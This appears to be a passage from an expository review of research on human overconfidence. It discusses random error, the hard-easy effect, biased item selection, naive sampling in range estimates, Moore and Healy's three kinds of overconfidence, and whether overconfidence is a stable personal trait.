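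Real people presumably fall between these extremes, switching from overconfidence to underconfidence at an accuracy of about 75%, the middle of the scale. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found the switch close to that point in 1977. Juslin and colleagues also point out that differences between people can have the same effect as error within one person. This happens when answers are pooled from people who feel equally sure but translate that feeling into different numbers.

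Random error explains both halves of the hard-easy effect, overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, with one mechanism. If people search mainly for reasons supporting their answer, that could explain the overconfidence, but Juslin and colleagues ask whether the search is supposed to turn into one for contrary reasons once accuracy passes 75%. People could still have this bias and make random errors too.

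Some regression effects may remain even when confidence and accuracy are measured without error. Suppose people are 70% confident about one topic but right 55% of the time, and the same gap appears however many questions and people the experimenter adds. Confidence and accuracy are then imperfectly correlated across topics. Juslin and colleagues regard this as a more genuine hard-easy effect, but they doubt that it shows a bias in how people process information.

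The scale-end effect weakens Brenner and colleagues' own illustration. The actual percentages in the personality experiment averaged 56%, close to the bottom of a scale where the lowest possible answer was 50%. Averaging each question over about 20 participants would cancel many ordinary errors, but not errors that can only go upwards. Still, the gap was 16 points, and Juslin and colleagues later estimated from their quiz data that scale-end errors would add only about 6 points even at an accuracy of 50%. If that estimate is roughly right for personality predictions, such errors explain less than half of the gap.

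### Does random error count as overconfidence?

Harvey objected that those who attribute overconfidence to random error seem to use "overconfidence" to mean something quite different from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. The term is ambiguous, because full-range ratings can be too extreme without being too high on average, as in the constructed example.

But the objection does not refute the critique. Once the experimenter converts those ratings into confidence in a chosen answer, the overconfidence score is +6.7 points, and that score is what cognitive psychologists had tried to explain. On a hard half-range test, error raises the score even if the person chooses first.

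The cause makes no immediate difference to someone who has to act on the ratings. If a forecaster's "90%" statements come true 80% of the time, the listener should treat "90%" as 80%, whether the forecaster is biased or merely inconsistent.

The cause matters more when we try to improve the ratings. Suppose many people rate the 1,200 statements, each making independent errors at the rates in the example. The average rating for a statement with a 90% chance of being true will approach 80%. Statements with an average rating of 80% will then be true 90% of the time, so the group is underconfident even though each member looked overconfident. Averaging would not remove a bias that everyone shared, such as a preference for supporting reasons.

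### Looking for a bias beyond the error

The 1994 model shows that unbiased judgment plus random error is enough to produce the typical findings, but not that people's judgments are unbiased. To test for bias, a researcher has to work out how much overconfidence the error would cause by itself and check whether the data contain more. In the constructed example, error alone reduces accuracy to 80% among statements rated 90%. If only 70% of them had been true, error would explain only half of the 20-point gap.

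Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997), in *On the importance of random error in the study of probability judgment*, developed a method for separating bias from random error, based partly on Wallsten and González-Vallejo's (1994) model of judgment. They applied it to a new study and found clear overconfidence, beyond what random error would produce in perfectly calibrated people.

This is better evidence of bias than an ordinary positive score, and two of its three authors had helped propose the error explanation. Wallsten also wrote a 1995 conference paper with Ariely and Zauberman, which Brenner and colleagues quote. It used randomly selected knowledge questions and reported overconfidence in both perceptual and knowledge tasks after "all statistical artifacts were ruled out". If the corrections were adequate, neither critique can fully explain that result.

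The dispute continued in 2000, when Brenner criticized the 1994 paper in *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* and Wallsten, Erev and Budescu replied with *The importance of theory*. But the 1997 study had already made clear that one could propose an error model without dismissing all overconfidence as an artefact.

Juslin and colleagues were not persuaded by the 1997 study, which they listed among several that had found overconfidence with difficult questions. They argued that when accuracy is below 75%, there are many reasons to expect a positive score without any bias. They would accept a bias as clearly established only if it appeared at most levels of difficulty.

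This objection is weaker against Budescu and colleagues' 1997 study than against studies that reported only raw scores. Juslin and colleagues acknowledged that the 1997 study had corrected for a random component much like their own response error. The scale-end effect therefore cannot explain the remaining overconfidence unless the correction was too small. But the correction would not solve every problem with hard questions. If a test contains many misleading questions, people will remain overconfident even after the researcher removes all the random error from their ratings.

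Requiring overconfidence at most levels of difficulty is also too strict for uncorrected scores. Random error lowers the overconfidence score on easy questions, so it can hide a real bias there, just as it can create a false one on hard questions. In the constructed example, a person with a real bias of 5 points would still score −5 on the clear statements. A fair test has to correct for error on both easy and hard questions, and use random samples of both.

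## Reviews and experiments that corrected for both problems

By June 1998, enough experiments had drawn their questions at random for Juslin and colleagues to compare them with experiments that had used selected questions. The comparison covered only two-choice general-knowledge tests that used the half-range scale, and left out data that an experimental treatment had changed. This gave 95 selected samples of questions and 35 representative ones, each answered by different people. A sample counted as representative only if the researchers had explicitly described it as a random draw from a defined class.

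| Average across samples | Selected (95) | Representative (35) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Correct | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence score | +9 | +1 |
| Size of score, ignoring its sign | 10 | 3 |

People were equally confident on both kinds of test, so the difference in the score came entirely from accuracy. The item-sampling critique predicts this, since extra exceptions to people's cues lower accuracy but not confidence. The last row shows that the average of +1 did not come just from large positive and negative scores cancelling out.

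Juslin and colleagues counted any study with an unclear description as selected, so some of the 95 selected samples may have been random. Such mistakes would make the two groups look more alike, so the true difference could be larger. Many of the random samples came from Sweden, but the difference appeared among both Swedish and non-Swedish participants.

The representative samples were still easier on average, as Griffin and Tversky had objected. To control for this, Juslin and colleagues compared the 12 representative samples with accuracy below 70% with 29 selected samples of the same difficulty. Accuracy averaged 65% in both groups, but the overconfidence score was +10 points for the selected samples and +5 for the representative ones.

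Selection therefore matters even when difficulty is the same. But the score of +5 on hard random samples has a margin of error of only 2 points, so people were overconfident on those too. Juslin and colleagues estimate that scale-end errors would produce 2 to 3 of those points. Twelve samples are too few to say much about the remaining 2 to 3.

### Why even a perfect judge shows a hard-easy effect

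Some of the remaining overconfidence on hard samples could come from the way researchers calculate the score. Because they subtract accuracy from confidence, any bad luck that lowers accuracy raises the score by the same amount. Suppose a person has exactly a 75% chance of being right on every question, and always says "75%". Here are three invented tests of 20 questions:

| Correct answers | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score |
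|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 85% | 75% | −10 |
| 15 | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 13 | 65% | 75% | +10 |

When two tests differ only by luck, the same person still looks underconfident on the "easy" one and overconfident on the "hard" one. Juslin and colleagues call this problem linear dependency. Using more questions helps, but testing more people doesn't remove the problem if they all answer the same questions, because everyone's accuracy drops when a test happens to include several questions where a familiar cue points to the wrong answer.

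Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out when the effect must appear. Let *d* be the proportion correct on a test and *f* the mean confidence, so that the overconfidence score is *f* − *d*. A hard-easy effect across tests means that *d* and *f* − *d* have a negative covariance, and

cov(*d*, *f* − *d*) = cov(*d*, *f*) − var(*d*)

The effect therefore appears whenever cov(*d*, *f*) is smaller than var(*d*), which is always true if mean confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does.

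Suppose a judge is calibrated on every question, meaning that the stated probability is always the true chance of being right. Each answer still turns out either right or wrong, so accuracy on a test is *d* = *f* + ε, where ε is luck, and the overconfidence score is −ε. Good luck raises accuracy and lowers the score, so their covariance is −var(ε), which is negative unless the judge is certain of every answer.

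A bored student who enters confidence ratings unrelated to the questions also shows the effect, because cov(*d*, *f*) is then zero and the result is −var(*d*).

Merkle then considered judges between these extremes by adding random error to calibrated judgments. If *t* is the true chance of being right on a question, the hard-easy effect is guaranteed as long as the error variance is below the average of *t*(1 − *t*). That average is .167 when the chances are spread evenly between 50% and 100%. Estimates of the error variance in real experiments run from about .015 to .03, so nearly any realistic test will produce the effect.

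In experiments by Keren and by Ronis and Yates, people were more overconfident on the easier task. Merkle replies that two tests are too few to show a trend. A pair of tests can show the opposite of the hard-easy effect by chance, even if the effect is clear across many tests.

Merkle concluded that the presence of the effect cannot help us choose between theories of confidence. That seems right, but the size of the effect can still help. A perfect judge's luck averages out on longer tests, so if the tests differ in real difficulty, the effect should shrink towards zero as researchers add questions. A large effect on very long tests would need an explanation other than luck.

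### How much of the effect remains after correction

Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, removed the linear dependency by splitting the questions on each topic into two sets. They used one set to measure how hard the topic was and the other to calculate the overconfidence score, so bad luck in the first set had no effect on the score. Across eight topics, they no longer found a significant hard-easy effect.

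Juslin and colleagues used the same method on 17 random samples from their own laboratory. They also estimated how much random error people made in using the scale and corrected for the scale-end effect. The slopes below show how the overconfidence score changes with accuracy. A slope of −.63 means the score falls by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy.

| Correction | Slope | Margin of error (95%) |
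|---|---|---|
| None | −.63 | ±.31 |
| Scale-end effect | −.41 | ±.31 |
| Linear dependency | −.42 | ±.27 |
| Both | −.20 | ±.27 |

With both corrections, the line predicts a score of only +3 points at 50% accuracy and −6 at 100%. The slope is not significantly different from zero, but its margin of error includes a slope of −.47, which would be a substantial effect. Juslin and colleagues also warned that they had applied one correction on top of another. Each depends on assumptions that are hard to check, and the errors could add up.

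Merkle, Sieck and Van Zandt found that the estimate of random error probably also includes some systematic bias. If so, the scale-end correction may have removed part of the bias that researchers were looking for. The corrected analysis makes a good case that the hard-easy effect is much smaller than it looks, but it can't establish that no effect remains.

Klayman and colleagues still found an overall tendency towards overconfidence in their three experiments, but little on two-choice questions. People were overconfident on some topics and underconfident on others, and difficulty did not explain these differences. This fits Hoffrage's result with equally difficult questions about German and US cities. Average overconfidence can therefore be near zero even when people are truly overconfident or underconfident on particular topics.

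### Why ranges are too narrow

The overconfidence in Klayman and colleagues' experiments was much greater when people gave ranges. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, note that often only about 40% of the true values fall inside ranges that people are 100% sure of.

Random error explains some of this. Suppose the errors in a person's best guesses follow a bell curve, and a range of the right width would contain 80% of the true values. A range half as wide contains only 48%, and one 1.5 times as wide contains 95%. Someone who alternates between the two gets the width right on average, but their ranges contain only about 71% of the true values, because narrowing a range lowers the percentage more than widening it by the same amount raises it.

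Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, separated the effect of varying range widths from a general tendency to make ranges too narrow. They found that varying widths contributed to overconfidence, but the general tendency was the main cause. Some ranges were only about 40% as wide as they needed to be.

Hansson and colleagues proposed that people make ranges too narrow because they rely on a few remembered examples. Asked about the population of Burma, a person might think of it as an Asian country and recall the populations of four others. What happens next depends on the question:

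- If the question supplies a range, such as 25 to 60 million, the person reports the share of remembered countries that fall inside it. Even a small sample gives a roughly unbiased estimate of a proportion.
- If the person has to produce a range, they take it from the spread of the remembered countries. A small sample usually leaves out the extremes, so the range comes out too narrow.

A small sample is also likely to be centred in the wrong place. A range based on four examples from a bell-shaped distribution and meant to contain 50% of cases contains only 39% if its centre is right, and 34% once errors in the centre are included. In a simulation with the populations of 188 countries, "100%" ranges based on three remembered countries contained only half of the true values. Hansson and colleagues call their account naive sampling because it assumes that people treat a small sample as if it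 matched the whole population.

In one experiment, 20 students produced 50%, 75% and 100% confidence ranges for the populations of randomly chosen countries. Another 20 students saw those ranges and judged how likely each was to contain the true figure. The students who produced the ranges were significantly more overconfident than those who judged them. When the second group later produced their own ranges, they became more overconfident too.

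Misleading questions can't easily explain this result, because a computer drew the countries at random and both groups were given the same ones. But the students who judged the ranges were overconfident by about 10 points, while the theory predicted almost no overconfidence. Hansson and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that both groups may have remembered the same countries, which would make the narrow ranges look better than they were, but the experiment did not test this.

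There may also be more than one cause. Juslin and colleagues mention a 1999 study in which random variation in people's judgments explained most of the difference between ranges and other formats, and people's tendency to stay too close to their first guess added a modest bias.

Hansson and colleagues deny that naive sampling is a bias in how people process information. They argue that people handle the examples correctly but have too few of them. Whether this counts as a bias depends partly on how the word is defined. A person who never allows for the small sample will keep making the same error, even if the questions are drawn at random.

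### Three kinds of overconfidence

The difference between choosing an answer and giving a range raises the question of whether both experiments measure the same thing. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), argued that researchers had used one word for three things:

- **Overestimation** is thinking that you did better than you did, such as believing you got five answers right when you got three.
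- **Overplacement** is thinking that you did better compared with other people than you did.
- **Overprecision** is being too certain that your beliefs are accurate.

The standard two-choice experiment cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. Someone who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur is too certain of a belief and also overestimates their chance of having answered correctly. Separating the two would require cases where someone is too sure that they did badly, but with only two choices, anyone who is sure that their answer is wrong should switch to the other one.

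Moore and Healy therefore asked about scores on whole quizzes. They gave 82 participants 18 quizzes of ten questions each and asked them to assign a probability to every possible score, for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. They paid more for more accurate predictions, which gave people a reason to be honest. After each quiz, but before seeing the answers, participants estimated their own scores as follows:

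| Quiz | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 |

This is a hard-easy effect in people's estimates of their totals. Moore and Healy explain it by supposing that people begin with an expectation about the quiz and then get an imperfect sense of how they did. A sensible estimate combines the two:

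expected score = *w* × prior expectation + (1 − *w*) × impression of performance

where *w* is between 0 and 1. If a quiz is harder than expected, the prior expectation pulls the estimate up, and people overestimate their scores. If it is easier than expected, they underestimate them.

People know even less about others' scores than about their own, so their estimates of others' scores stay closer to what they expected before the quiz. On a hard quiz, they therefore overestimate their own scores but overestimate others' scores even more, and wrongly conclude that they did worse than others. On an easy quiz, they underestimate others' scores more than their own and conclude that they did better. Moore and Healy found both patterns, which is evidence against treating overestimation and overplacement as signs of the same inflated self-image.

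The hard quizzes were so difficult that scale-end errors may also have contributed, since a person who scored 0 or 1 can hardly underestimate their score. Moore and Healy's theory does not require such limits, but this part of the experiment can't rule out their effect.

Their theory does not explain overprecision, which they found more persistent than the other two kinds of overconfidence. Naive sampling is one possible explanation, at least when people give ranges.

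Overestimation can also persist when people have excellent information about themselves. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* surveyed 3,388 tournament chess players from 22 countries, who had played in tournaments for an average of 18.8 years. Chess players have a public Elo rating, a number that changes with their results. On average, the players put their ability 89 points above their rating. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 89 points above an opponent should score about 62% against them, counting draws as half a win.

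Misleading quiz questions can't explain the chess result, and random errors in both directions would mostly cancel in an average. Ratings can lag behind improving players' ability, which might account for some of the gap. The result is evidence for overestimation, but not for the older claim about general knowledge, because a player's opinion of their own strength is different from their confidence in an answer.

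### Are some people consistently overconfident?

Klayman and colleagues also reported stable differences between people. Researchers have since disagreed about whether overconfidence is a trait, that is, whether the same people tend to be overconfident on different tasks and at different times.

Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, argued that it is. In their test, people see blurred images for a quarter of a second, guess what each one shows, and estimate how many they got right. The images are almost impossible to make out, so a high estimate has little to do with skill. People's results predicted, among other things, their belief in conspiracy theories and how well they could tell true news headlines from false ones.

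Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, were more doubtful. In the first of several preregistered studies, 381 baseball fans predicted the winners of games, solved visual puzzles and guessed people's weights from photographs. The average correlation between tasks was only .12 for overestimation and .10 for overplacement. In another study, people predicted American football games twice, a week apart. The correlations between the two occasions were .29 for overestimation and .21 for overplacement.

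Overprecision looked much more stable, with an average correlation of .68 across the three tasks in the first study. But Li and colleagues measured it by asking participants to estimate the spread of everyone's scores and comparing each estimate with the real spread. The real spread is the same for everyone, so the correlation shows only that some people consistently give narrower estimates than others. On average the estimates were too wide, which is underprecision.

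Different measures of certainty also agreed poorly. In another study, 242 people estimated their score on the blurred-image test and then showed how certain they were with a rating, a bet, a 90% range and a set of probabilities. The average correlation between these measures was .11, compared with .46 in a simulation of rational people whose answers contained similar amounts of noise.

Luck probably lowered some of the correlations between tasks. The baseball fans did no better than chance, so subtracting their accuracy from their confidence mostly added noise. The two sides addressed this problem in *Is Overconfidence a Trait?*, an adversarial collaboration, which is a study designed jointly by researchers who disagree. They agreed on the analysis in advance and gave 942 US adults tasks on which performance was meant to be random. People who were confident on one task tended to be confident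 on the others, which supports the idea that overconfidence is a trait. Li and colleagues replied that the tasks all measured confidence in much the same way, which could make people look more consistent than they are.

Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, combined many measures and found a "core overconfidence" that was stable over time and common to all three kinds. They agreed that correlations between single measures tend to be modest. The two findings are compatible, because errors cancel when researchers average many measures. If *k* measures have an average correlation of *r* with each other, the reliability of their average is

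*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Li and colleagues found a correlation of .12 for overestimation, at which ten measures would give a reliability of about .58. So some people do seem to be more overconfident than others, but a score from one task is a poor way to identify them.

Genes appear to explain only a small part of these differences. In *Heritability of different measures of overconfidence*, Tymula (2025) studied 1,120 twins and estimated heritability at about 19% for overestimation and 17% for overplacement. Most of the variation came from influences that twins do not share. This category also includes measurement error, so if the tests were as noisy as those of Li and colleagues, the true influence of genes could be larger.
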